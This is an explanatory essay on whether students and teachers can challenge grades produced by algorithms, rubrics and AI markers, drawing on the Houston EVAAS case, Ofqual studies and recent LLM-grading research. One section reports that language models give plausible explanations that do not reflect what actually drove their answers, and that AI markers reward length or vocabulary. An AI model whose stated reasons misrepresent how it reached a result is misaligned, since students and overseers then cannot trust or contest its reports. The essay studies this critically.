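The International Baccalaureate, which runs a school-leaving diploma taken in many countries, also cancelled its exams in 2020. It calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and data about each school's past results. In August, the Norwegian data protection authority gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades. It considered them unfair and inaccurate because they depended partly on how other students at the school had done, when a grade should reflect the student's own achievement. The history student had the same objection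 but no appeal in which to raise it. The authority, however, was relying on data protection law, which applies whatever grounds of appeal an exam organisation offers. The International Baccalaureate revised its grades later that month.

### Houston's secret scores

The Houston school district licensed software called EVAAS from a private company, SAS, to measure how much each teacher contributed to her pupils' progress. The software compared the growth in her pupils' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 went into the lowest of five bands.

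Teachers could lose their jobs because of these scores. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it added low scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little the teachers could check. SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets and wouldn't show them even to the district, which never audited the scores. Each teacher received a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to her and the share of their teaching that the district credited to her. The district admitted that nobody could reproduce a score from this information, and the teachers' expert witness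 couldn't do so even with much more access to the underlying code.

A teacher who found a mistake in her score might not have been able to get it corrected. The district told teachers that it couldn't change a single score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which it would have to pay for again and which might change everyone else's score. The court described this as "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher would have needed the data behind all the other scores to be sure that her own was right.

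Texas law gave teachers facing dismissal a hearing and let them see the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and present their own case. But the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take away someone's property without due process of law, and for many teachers a continuing job counts as property. Earlier cases had established that a teacher must learn the reason for her dismissal in enough detail to show any error in it. The hearings didn't seem to meet that standard, because nobody at them could check the teacher's score.

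The court relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. Someone had destroyed the samples before the controllers could have them retested. They could question the laboratory's director about his methods, but the appeals court held that they were also entitled to test the accuracy of the results themselves. The Texas court thought the teachers were in a similar position, and in one respect a stronger one, because a drug test is a routine way to detect a substance, while experts still disagreed about whether scores like these could measure good teaching.

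The district objected that the Constitution doesn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The court agreed, but said the district couldn't violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to drop the policy, not to disclose the algorithm.

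### What the court left open

The court never held a trial. The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial, but the court refused it on the due process claim about checking scores. The court wrote that, on the evidence so far, teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. This was a strong signal about how a trial might go, but it wasn't a final judgment that the district had broken the law.

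The district won on everything else. The court rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were so biased and unstable that using them was irrational, saying that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. It also rejected claims that the system was too vague and denied teachers equal protection. When the court discussed whether teachers could check a score's accuracy, it considered only whether SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. A teacher who accepted the calculation but thought test scores were a poor measure of her teaching would have lost.

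The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the union's announcement, reposted by Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher as long as she could not independently test or challenge her score. The district also agreed to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In a statement published by the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the teachers' side said the settlement would end such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

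### Opposite gaps

England published its grading method and let schools check the data, but students couldn't appeal on the basis of their own work. Houston's teachers couldn't check the method used to score them, though they did have a constitutional ground for a challenge and a hearing.

Houston's teachers would have been much better off if Houston had been as open as Ofqual. A teacher could have found a wrong test score, worked out what difference it made and presented this at the hearing she was already entitled to. The right that the Texas court recognised would have helped the history student much less. She could have repeated the calculation and confirmed that 95.9% of 20 students is closer to 19 than to 20, but the board had followed the published rules correctly, and those rules took no account of what she could do in history.

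In both systems, correcting one person's result could change other people's. Ofqual used this as an argument against individual appeals, while the Texas court saw it as a reason to worry about the scores. The court's view seems better. An institution that chooses a method linking everyone's results shouldn't be able to use that choice as an excuse for refusing individual appeals. Marking against a rubric usually avoids this problem. If the university finds the two missing sources and raises the essay student's referencing mark from 2 to 3, her classmates' marks stay the same.

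## Written criteria: the argument that they enable challenge, and how much they settle

The essay student could spot the miscounted sources because her rubric required six. Her case alone does not show that students can challenge any mark once they have the criteria. Fröhlich and Schlippe (2025), in *RubiSCoT*, make this broader claim for a system in which an LLM assesses bachelor's and master's theses. They write that because its criteria are explicit, students and teachers "can directly challenge specific rubric applications rather than questioning an opaque judgment".

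Getting from a written rubric to a successful challenge takes four premises:

1. The criteria fix, before marking, what earns each mark.
2. The marker, human or software, produced the mark by applying them.
3. Someone other than the marker can show that the work and the criterion do not match.
4. The institution treats such a mismatch as a reason to change the mark.

If the second premise is false, the student may be disputing reasons that had nothing to do with her mark. Her challenge can also fail even though she is right if the fourth is false. Whether these two premises hold depends on the particular software and institution. The first and third depend mostly on the criteria, so we can test them by looking at what rubrics contain and how people use them.

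A sample RubiSCoT report on a methodology chapter contains eight scores, each with a sentence of reasons. The score for validation is 74%, with the comment that "reliability checks could be expanded for greater rigor". On the system's scale, 60% to 74% is satisfactory and 75% to 89% is good, so the student has missed the higher level by one point. She can see that she fell short on validation, but not how many reliability checks would have been enough.

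The level descriptions give her only limited help. In the example rubric for literature reviews, good coverage has "minor omissions in foundational or recent studies", while satisfactory coverage "lacks depth in some areas". She could use this wording to argue for one level over the other, but not for 74% over 70%, because both scores fall under the same description. At best, a rubric like this determines the level, and the marker still has to choose the mark within it.

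### Rules and standards

Legal theorists would call "cites six sources" a rule and "uses evidence critically" a standard. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* distinguishes the two by when somebody decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the legislature has decided in advance how fast is too fast, and the court only has to find out how fast the driver was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because the court must also decide, after the event, what counted as excessive.

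In the same way, the student's department decided in advance that six sources were enough and left the marker to count them. It also wrote the criterion on critical use of evidence in advance, but the marker works out much of what that means for an essay on this topic while reading. The first premise is therefore true of the rule about sources but only partly true of the standard for using evidence.

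Kaplow also argued that rules take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation will come up many times. A department with 1,000 answers to one question might sensibly spend a week writing detailed rules, but a lecturer setting a new essay for a class of twelve probably wouldn't.

Even rules leave some cases undecided. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart said that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they have clear cases and unclear ones where somebody has to choose. For the six-source rule, the unclear cases include the interview and the two chapters from one book.

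The criterion "uses evidence critically" has a far wider fringe of unclear cases, but it also has a core of clear ones. If a marker gives 5 out of 5 for evidence to an essay that quotes its sources but never comments on them, anyone who knows the subject could show that the mark is wrong. The student could also show that a 0 was wrong by pointing to the page where she weighs two sources against each other. But she got 2 and wants 3, and the criterion doesn't clearly settle which of those marks is right.

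An essay on vagueness in the online philosophy magazine 3:16 AM argues that finer criteria and more training may reduce ambiguity but can't remove a vague word's borderline cases. The department therefore may not be able to solve this problem by defining its terms more carefully. The essay draws on epistemicism, the theory that vague words have exact boundaries nobody can know. If this theory is right, there may be a fact about whether a borderline essay deserves 2 or 3, but nobody could show what it is, and the third premise requires someone to show it. The student has the same practical problem if no such fact exists.

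### Sadler's case against preset criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) examines analytic marking, where the marker scores each criterion and combines the scores. He argues that for work that can succeed in many different ways, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations, the criteria and the rule for combining scores can't always produce the right grade by themselves. He calls this problem indeterminacy and argues that clearer wording wouldn't fix it.

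One reason is that every rubric is a selection. Lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler assembled more than 50 from published lists and could have added more. Some essays will have an important strength or weakness that the rubric omits. He also thinks that people learn to recognise some qualities only through experience and may never be able to put them into words, so even a very long list would be incomplete.

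Another is adding up scores, which lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on any other. On the student's rubric, an essay with full marks for thesis, structure and referencing but none for evidence would get 15 out of 20, above the pass mark of 12. Many lecturers would want to fail it. The department could require a minimum score on each criterion, but a weakness on one may also matter much more when the work is weak on another, and six criteria make 15 pairs. Sadler doubts that a more elaborate formula would be practical. He thinks splitting the criteria further makes matters worse, because someone then has to combine more parts into an overall judgement.

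Sadler developed these points in conversations with academics and gives no figures for how common the problems are. He reports that markers often form an overall view of the work first and then adjust the criterion scores until the total matches it, which is a problem for anyone relying on a rubric to challenge a human marker. Suppose a lecturer had decided on a total of 11 and then divided it among the criteria. If the student proved that she deserved 3 for evidence, the lecturer might feel that the 4 for structure had been too high. Sadler concludes that analytic marking creates a "veil of rigour" that makes it hard for students to question a grade, which is almost the opposite of what Fröhlich and Schlippe claim.

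Sadler's argument casts more doubt on whether rubrics make marking accurate than on whether they let students challenge their marks. He asks whether a rubric yields the grade that the work deserves. He assumes that such a grade exists, and admits that this begs a question. A student who challenges a mark can rely on the more modest claim that a university which publishes four criteria has in effect promised to mark by them. Sadler describes the list as an implicit contract. If a lecturer took off a mark for dull prose and the rubric didn't mention style, the student would have a good complaint, even if dull prose does make an essay worse.

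The contract doesn't help her if her essay has a strength that the rubric leaves out. It also doesn't help with her mark for evidence, where she and the marker agree on which criterion applies but disagree about what it means.

### Whether markers share a reading of the criteria

Sue Bloxham and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016). They used a version of an interview technique called the repertory grid with 24 experienced assessors in the UK from four contrasting subjects. Each assessor compared pieces of student work from their own subject, named the qualities that distinguished them, and scored the work on those qualities. The assessors differed in which qualities they chose, how they ranked them and what scores they gave.

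The researchers then looked closely at the historians and found five sources of disagreement. The historians used different criteria, and when they used the same one, they sometimes meant different things by it. They also expected different standards of work for the same criterion. A single criterion could contain several smaller ones that emerged only when the researchers probed. Finally, the historians weighted the criteria differently. Bloxham and colleagues concluded that some variation is inevitable and that universities should be honest with students about it.

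Since these assessors supplied their own criteria, the study is better evidence of what markers notice than of how closely they would follow a rubric. A fixed list of criteria with fixed weights should remove the first and last sources of disagreement. The other three could easily remain, because they arise within a single criterion.

*AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RubiSCoT, gives some support to this. In the study, 84 thesis supervisors divided 100 percentage points among the criteria for each part of a thesis. Their average weights differed most from the software's on criteria that call for interpretation. For example, they gave "analytical synthesis" in the literature review 15.5 points less than the software did.

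Gursahaney and colleagues then reran the software on 80 theses with the supervisors' weights. Under the original weights, its chapter scores had differed from the human scores by 11.18% on average. The best new weighting reduced this to 10.85%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Pairs of supervisors who had assessed the same thesis differed by only 4.44%, although Gursahaney and colleagues don't report whether the second supervisor had seen the first one's scores.

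So getting the weights right hardly helped. Gursahaney and colleagues suggest that people and software may differ mainly in how they interpret the criteria and evaluate the evidence. Another possible explanation is that weights have little effect when the scores are all similar. The eight scores in the sample report range from 70% to 85%, so moving 16 points of weight from one criterion to another would change that student's total by at most 2.4 points.

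### How often trained examiners agree

England's exam boards train examiners to use each mark scheme and check the marking while it is under way, so the marks these examiners give are a good test of how much written criteria can settle. One check uses "seeds", answers that senior examiners have already marked. The boards mix these in with the rest, typically about one in twenty, and examiners don't know which they are.

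*Marking consistency metrics*, a study for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, examined how often students get their "definitive" grade, the one they would receive if every answer got the mark that senior examiners would give it. The study used 16.4 million comparisons between marks from summer 2017, nearly all of them from seeds.

For each question, they calculated the mean and the variance of the gap between ordinary examiners' marks and the definitive ones. They added these up across the exam, assuming that errors on different questions are independent, and treated the total error as normally distributed. Suppose the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ marks. If a script is *a* marks above the bottom of its grade and *b* marks below the next grade, the chance that it gets the definitive grade is

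*P* = Φ(*b*/σ) − Φ(−*a*/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If σ is 4 and the grade is 10 marks wide, a script in the middle has a 79% chance of its definitive grade, while one at the very bottom has a 49% chance. Rhead and colleagues averaged such probabilities over the marks that students actually got.

The results varied enormously by subject. For whole qualifications, the probability ranged from 0.96 for one in maths to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Single exam papers did worse, as these averages across GCSE, AS and A level show:

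| Subject | Average chance that a paper gets its definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Maths | 87.5% |
| Chemistry | 86.1% |
| Physics | 80.5% |
| Biology | 79.2% |
| Geography | 60.2% |
| Sociology | 56.9% |
| English literature | 51.0% |
| History | 50.9% |
| English language and literature | 44.6% |

Grades for whole qualifications are more reliable than grades for single papers because errors on different papers partly cancel out. With three similar papers, each grade covers three times as many marks, but the standard deviation of the error is only about 1.7 times as large.

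Maths mark schemes consist largely of rules and English ones largely of standards, so the order of the subjects is what we would expect from Kaplow's distinction. But the table also reflects how close together the grade boundaries are, since the same marking error is more likely to change a grade when the boundaries are close. Measuring agreement on individual questions avoids that problem. Schools Week reported that, in an earlier Ofqual study, examiners had a 95% chance of matching the definitive mark on a physics question and a 50% chance on an English one. This comparison still makes English marking look slightly less reliable than it is, because English questions tend to carry more marks and so leave more room to differ.

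A grade can differ from the definitive grade without being wrong. The boards record one definitive mark per answer, although Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that some answers have more than one legitimate mark. An article in FE Week overlooks this. It applies a figure of about 61% for GCSE English to 120,026 students who had to resit after getting a grade 3, and concludes that 46,810 of them had the wrong grade and that about half of those should have passed. The calculation also assumes that the average for all grades holds for grade 3. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reports research that attributes even more resits to who marked the paper.

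Whatever the true number, many students must be in this position, and most would struggle to challenge the result. They can't point to a passage the examiner misread or a line of the mark scheme she ignored. A different examiner might have placed the same answer slightly higher. A board will change a grade only if a review finds a marking error, and Tes notes that reviewers looked at just 2.7% of GCSE component marks in summer 2025.

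The same study also found that, in every qualification, students had a more than 95% chance of getting either the definitive grade or one next to it. Mark schemes and training bring examiners' marks close together even in English, so a mark that is far out should stand out on a second reading. Marking consistency on six-mark questions was stable between 2013 and 2017. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual still cited its consistency research as evidence that marking is generally good.

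### Splitting criteria into yes/no questions

If standards leave too much to the marker, perhaps the department should replace them with rules. It could split each criterion into small yes-or-no questions that anyone with the essay could answer. The first premise would then hold because the questions would specify what earns each mark, and the third would hold because another person could check the answers.

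In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, Chen, Chow and colleagues (2026) tried this with engineering maths at the University of Melbourne. They wrote 71 questions for 15 exercises that prepare students for laboratory work, with three to six questions per exercise. A student gets full marks or nothing on each question.

In one exercise, students must say whether a system is linear and prove their answer. The original rubric had three levels, and the middle one gave 3 or 4 marks for an incomplete or faulty proof. The new version has five one-mark questions. Two of them are whether the student correctly identified the system as linear and whether she proved additivity, which means that adding two valid input-output pairs gives another valid pair.

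Two of the researchers, who had both taught the course, answered the questions separately for ten students per exercise. They agreed on 83% of the answers, but on one linearity proof, one awarded 1 mark and the other 4. Chen and colleagues attributed 73% of the disagreements to interpretation, for example of whether a partly correct step was good enough, and the rest to slips such as misreading.

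The two researchers then discussed their disagreements and settled on agreed answers. The more experienced researcher's first answers matched these 93.8% of the time, and the other's matched 86.8%. The AI, a university tool running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old, matched 92.5%. That is impressive, especially since the researchers' first answers had shaped the agreed ones and the AI's had not.

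With 71 questions and ten students for each, there were about 710 judgements, so the AI's score implies about 53 mistakes. Chen and colleagues sorted them by cause, and the causes differ in how much a student could do about them:

| Cause | Share | Approximate number | What the student could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI and the researchers interpreted the question or the answer differently | 49.1% | 26 | Very little, if both readings are reasonable |
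| The AI overlooked or misread something | 22.7% | 12 | The line it got wrong |
| The student used a valid method that nobody had foreseen | 13.2% | 7 | That the method works, although the answer to the yes/no question may still be no |
| The AI rejected an answer equivalent to the right one | 7.5% | 4 | A short calculation |
| The researchers were wrong and the AI was right | 7.5% | 4 | Nothing, since the mark was correct |

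The misreadings and rejected equivalents make up about 30% of the total, and the yes/no format works well for these. In one case, the AI refused a mark for an expression even though it stated in its comment that the expression was equal to the required answer, so the student would only have to quote the comment to challenge the mark.

Interpretation is a bigger problem in maths than one might expect. One student wrote a condition for a repeating signal as *x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − *T*) instead of the more usual *x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* + *T*). The AI counted this as incorrect notation and the researcher didn't. Even a rule-like criterion such as "Does the solution have any incorrect notation?" needs interpretation, because "incorrect", like any other general word, has borderline cases. Similarly, applying "correctly prove" requires someone to decide how many steps a student may leave out.

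Splitting a criterion into separate questions makes mistakes easier to locate, but it also gives the AI more chances to make them. If the AI answers each question correctly 92.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five linearity questions right for only 68% of students, leaving about a third with at least one marking error. If its errors cluster in difficult scripts, fewer students will be affected.

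The unforeseen methods are the most troubling for the four-premise argument. The questions followed the method taught in lectures, so a student who solved the problem another way could be right and still get a no. The question fixed in advance what earned the mark, and anyone can confirm that she didn't do it. The first and third premises both hold, but they support a mark she doesn't deserve. She would have had a strong challenge under a vaguer criterion such as "gives a valid proof", but the precise one leaves her having to dispute the question itself.

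Something similar could happen on the linearity exercise. Its fourth question is whether the student proved that any linear combination of two valid pairs is also valid. This is equivalent to additivity and homogeneity together, which already earn marks under the second and third questions. (Homogeneity means that multiplying a valid pair by a number gives another valid pair.) A student who went straight to the combined proof would have proved both properties, but a literal marker could deny her two marks because she didn't prove them separately. Sadler noticed similar overlap in essay rubrics.

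### What the splitting costs

The department could split "uses evidence critically" into questions like these:

- Does the essay identify a limitation of at least one source?
- Does it compare two sources that disagree?
- Does it explain which of them the student relies on?

The student can point to the page where she weighs two sources and claim the second mark, and perhaps the others.

But a poor essay could earn the first mark with "This source is old and may be unreliable" and the rest with two more sentences of the same quality. An excellent essay might use sources so well chosen that they need no criticism, and get no marks. Sadler's demanding test for any set of criteria is to look for outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them and mediocre work that does. These three questions fail both parts. The student's mark would be easier to check but would be a poorer measure of how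 well she uses evidence.

Teaching would probably change too. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, warn that an assessment can work well at first but deteriorate as teachers respond to it. If an AI rewarded only long-windedness, they write, teachers would eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. If the department published its three questions, most essays would soon contain a token sentence about the limitations of a source, and the first question would no longer distinguish good essays from bad ones.

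How much this matters depends on whether the checklist item is the skill the course is meant to teach. The Melbourne exercises contributed little to the grade and prepared students for the laboratory. A student who learns to prove additivity because it earns a mark has still learned something she needs, but she may learn to insert a sentence about limitations without learning to evaluate a source.

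A sensible department might therefore write rules for referencing, leave evidence as a standard, and tell students which is which, so that they know they can challenge some marks by counting and others only by argument. But marks that anyone can check cause fewer awkward disputes, so the department would have to keep resisting the temptation to give referencing more weight than it deserves.

### Ranking essays without a rubric

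Comparative judgement does away with written criteria altogether. A judge looks at two scripts and picks the better one. After many judges have made many such choices, a statistical model places all the scripts on a single scale. In the usual model, if two scripts have the values *a* and *b*, the chance that a judge prefers the first is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Two scripts with equal values each win half the time. A script one unit better wins 73% of the time, and one two units better wins 88%. Software finds the values that best fit the judges' choices, and someone then decides where to set the grade boundaries on that scale.

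Christodoulou and Wheadon run No More Marking, a company that provides comparative judgement and has used AI judges alongside human ones for about a year. By the company's own figures, two people judging creative writing agree on about 85% of pairs, and its AI judges agree with people on 82% to 83%. The company also reports that its AI judges agree with one another more often than people do. When Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements between AI and human judges, she finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

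If the essay student's department marked this way, she could still raise some specific objections. The scan might be missing a page, or the department might have attached her name to someone else's script. She could ask how many judges saw her essay and whether one of them made choices badly out of line with everyone else's. She could also object to a mistaken click, which the other judges' choices might reveal.

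However, she couldn't pursue her original complaint. There is no criterion she could argue her use of evidence met, and no judge has given a reason for preferring another essay. The first premise is false by design. Christodoulou acknowledges that AI markers may be black boxes, but she has also considered whether human markers might be equally unable to explain their decisions.

The student might do better to argue by comparison. She could ask for anonymous copies of a few essays just above the pass mark and try to show that hers is at least as good. Another reader could judge the same comparison, so the third premise partly holds even without written criteria.

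This method is least decisive for students near a boundary. The 85% agreement between human judges is an average over easy and difficult pairs. The model assumes that judges divide evenly between two essays of equal quality, so they agree least on the pairs that a borderline student would want to dispute. Reversing a choice in her favour would also lower the other essay's value, though usually only slightly if many judges had compared it with other scripts. The department could instead send her essay out for another 20 comparisons, which would place it more precisely on the scale but still wouldn't give her a reason for the result that she could accept or dispute.

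## Whether the rubric explains the mark an AI gave

Comparative judgement gives a student no reasons for her mark, whereas an LLM with a rubric gives her one for each criterion. She will naturally assume that she got the mark for those reasons. The argument for written criteria depends on this assumption being true, because its second premise is that the marker produced the mark by applying the criteria.

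Developers sometimes assume that the rubric explains the mark an AI gave. In *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models*, Zhang and Luo (2026) describe a system in which GPT-4o scores students' written reflections from 0 to 3 on four criteria and briefly explains each score. They call the output an "explicit, auditable record of how each score is assigned and why". They compared the scores with those of human graders and asked graders to rate the comments that students would see. Neither check shows whether the explanations reflect how GPT-4o arrived at the scores.

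A stated reason is faithful if it contributed to the mark in the way the comment describes. An LLM's stated reasons may not be faithful, partly because of how it writes. It produces text in small pieces, each based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. If it writes "evidence: 2" and then a sentence about uncritical use of sources, the sentence can't have caused the 2. Zhang and Luo list the score before the explanation when they describe their system's output.

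If an AI is asked for its reasons before the mark, they can affect the mark, but they may still leave out what mattered. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but the experiment shows why a sensible-sounding explanation isn't evidence that the model reached its answer that way.

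Human markers have the same problem. Sadler's lecturers settled on a total and then adjusted the criterion scores to match it. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) tested whether criterion scores or quoted passages do more to support a mark. They used 400 sets of scores and comments by 10 human tutors on 100 school essays. They rebuilt a total score from each set, then removed parts of the set and recalculated the total. Removing certain criteria changed the total a lot, but removing quotations hardly changed it, so they suggested that tutors may pick quotations afterwards to justify a score.

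But their formula makes the result for quotations almost inevitable. For each criterion, it gives every quotation the fraction of the marks that the tutor awarded, then averages those fractions. If a tutor gives 3 out of 4 for description and quotes three passages, each passage counts as 0.75, so the average is 0.75. The average stays the same until you remove all three passages, when the formula counts the criterion as zero. The tutors never re-marked anything, and Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't reveal what caused the scores. To find the cause, somebody has to change something and get a new mark, which is much easier with software than with people.

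### Changing one thing in the essay

The most direct test is to change one feature of the work and see which marks change. Suppose the university wants to know whether the essay student lost a mark because the software miscounted her sources. It reformats the two references the software missed, changes nothing else, and checks in the new comment that the software now counts six sources. A prompted LLM can give the same essay different marks, so the university has the software mark each version 20 times and compares the averages.

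If her average for referencing rises from about 2 to about 3 and her other marks don't change, the comment gave the real reason for her mark. If the software now counts six sources and still gives her 2, the number of sources didn't affect the mark. If her marks for thesis, evidence and structure rise too, the software probably isn't marking the four criteria separately.

Researchers call this spill-over a halo effect, meaning that an overall impression of the work affects the scores for individual qualities. It is hard to spot from accuracy figures because students who write well tend to do well on most criteria. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) points out that a system could match human scores on each criterion quite closely just by tracking how good the writing is overall.

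*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for halo effects by having 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen mark 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. When a model gave all its criterion scores in one response, the scores reflected a common impression of the essay. Asking for each score in a separate request halved the effect, which suggests an easy improvement for any department that asks for all the scores at once. A close comparison with trained human raters found no credible evidence that the models' halo was stronger, though an earlier comparison had suggested it was at least as strong.

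In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang (2026) identified patterns in the internal activity of 25 downloadable models that corresponded to different rubric criteria, then altered the activity along each pattern to see how the scores changed. The patterns largely affected scores in the same way, and the parts specific to one criterion did not selectively control that criterion's score. This was true even of the seven models whose scores agreed best with human ones. However, the largest model had about 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and all were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A modern chatbot told to apply a rubric may separate the criteria better.

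### Removing or swapping the rubric

If the criteria produce the mark, removing them should change it, unless the model would have applied much the same standards without them.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and mark the answers. For 12 of the questions, Lin deleted the criteria and level descriptions but left the official answer in the prompt, which made no measurable difference. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between markers, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria. When Lin also removed the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and the average mark rose by about 7% of full marks.

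A student who challenged her mark by quoting one of those criteria would be relying on text that the software did not need. She might still be right, since the criteria and the official answer will often support the same mark. The result is also a poor guide to essays, which usually have no official answer.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five AI models mark 1,151 AI-written answers to school and textbook physics questions. Three people had also marked the answers. The models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) marked each answer once with no solution, once with the official solution and once with a solution the researchers had made wrong, for example by flipping a sign or doubling the main number. The average of the five models' marks differed from the human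 mark by 12.7% of the available marks with no solution, 8.3% with the official one and 31.6% with the false one.

The reference solution did affect the marks, as the second premise requires, but that didn't make the marks right. On five questions worth several marks each, because an answer didn't match the false solution, all five models gave it zero when it deserved full marks. "Your answer differs from the model solution" would have been a faithful explanation of those zeros. The zeros were partly due to the prompt, which told the models to compare answers with the solution and be strict.

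The results were different for essays. Yeadon and colleagues also had the models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays, with and without a guide to the expected content. The average mark was 52.4 without the guide and 53.6 with it, while human markers averaged 66.3. The guide's effect on accuracy varied by model. GPT-5.2's average error fell from 11.0 marks to 8.7, while Grok's rose from 9.6 to 14.5.

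With or without the guide, the models' ranking of the scripts bore almost no relation to the human ranking. The human markers hardly agreed with one another either, so there was little consensus for the models to match. The average correlation between two people's rankings was 0.054, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When the researchers added five example scripts with their marks, the models' average mark rose to 64.0, but their ranking didn't improve. The examples apparently taught the models what marks people usually give, but not which scripts people mark higher.

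### Causes that no comment mentions

The essay student's rubric has no criterion for length or vocabulary, so neither should affect her mark except by helping her make her case. To test for length, the university could add sentences that repeat points she has already made, then mark both versions. The substance is the same, so if the longer version consistently gets a higher mark, the marking is rewarding padding. To test for vocabulary, the university could replace plain words with rarer ones and compare the marks in the same way.

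The best evidence about real university essays comes from a Cambridge-led project. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compares marks from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the official marks for 761 undergraduate psychology essays. The three models' combined marks matched the human degree class for fewer than half of the essays, with large differences between universities:

| University | Essays | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference in marks (out of 100) |
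|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

These figures probably overstate the software's performance slightly, because OpRaise tried 27 prompts per model on 153 of the essays, picked the best, and then included those essays in the results. But two human markers often disagree about an essay's class too, and at Cambridge the correlation between AI and human marks was close to what one would expect between two people.

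The models gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with more complex sentences, a wider range of words and more explicit links between ideas. These effects were small, and strongest for vocabulary, but the human marks had almost no relationship with the same features. This is weaker evidence than a padding test, because the essays also differed in other ways. A student who uses a wide range of words may also have more to say. But if that fully explained the models' higher marks, the human marks should have risen with vocabulary too.

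Lin found that models marking with a rubric did not prefer longer answers. Longer answers to a question did tend to score higher, but comparing the models that wrote them showed no reward for length itself. This doesn't contradict OpRaise's finding about essays, because Lin used AI-written exam answers, many of which were short and had an official answer for comparison.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT marked 50 first-year bioscience essays using a rubric with seven criteria. When GPT-5.1 Instant had only the rubric and an essay, its average overall mark was 3.6 below the human average of 66.1. When it marked the essays one after another in the same chat, its average was 7.3 above. The average moved by about 11 marks out of 100, although the essays and the rubric were the same. The researchers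 could only speculate about why. A student could not tell from her seven comments that her mark depended partly on what else was in the chat.

### Do AI markers give higher marks than people?

Kay and colleagues tested two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, in four ways each, and seven of the eight combinations gave a higher average mark than the human markers. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports this finding and also mentions a 40-mark gap between an AI mark and a human one, but that gap was for a single criterion, organisation. For whole essays, ChatGPT's marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it.

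ChatGPT also bunched its marks in the middle, which matters more than the average but doesn't show up in it. Kay and colleagues calculate that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. These figures may exaggerate the bunching, because only one lecturer had marked each essay. Some of the 50s were probably harsh and some of the 80s generous, and even a perfect marker would put those essays closer to the middle. But OpRaise found the same bunching with newer models and moderated human marks. Each AI gave several marks fewer than people did to essays they had marked at 75, and several more to essays they had marked at 50.

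So a weak student may well gain from AI marking and a strong one lose. The choice of model matters too. The models in Yeadon and colleagues' study marked physics essays about 14 marks lower than people did. Among the 12 models in Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and the most generous differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Such differences nearly vanished in Lin's study, where the judges had an official answer to work from. Each of the six main judges gave an average mark that differed from the group's average by no more than 1.2% of full marks.

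### Marking the same essay again

The easiest test is to have the software mark the same essay more than once. If it gives the student 2 for evidence on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, the difference can't come from her essay or the rubric, because neither has changed.

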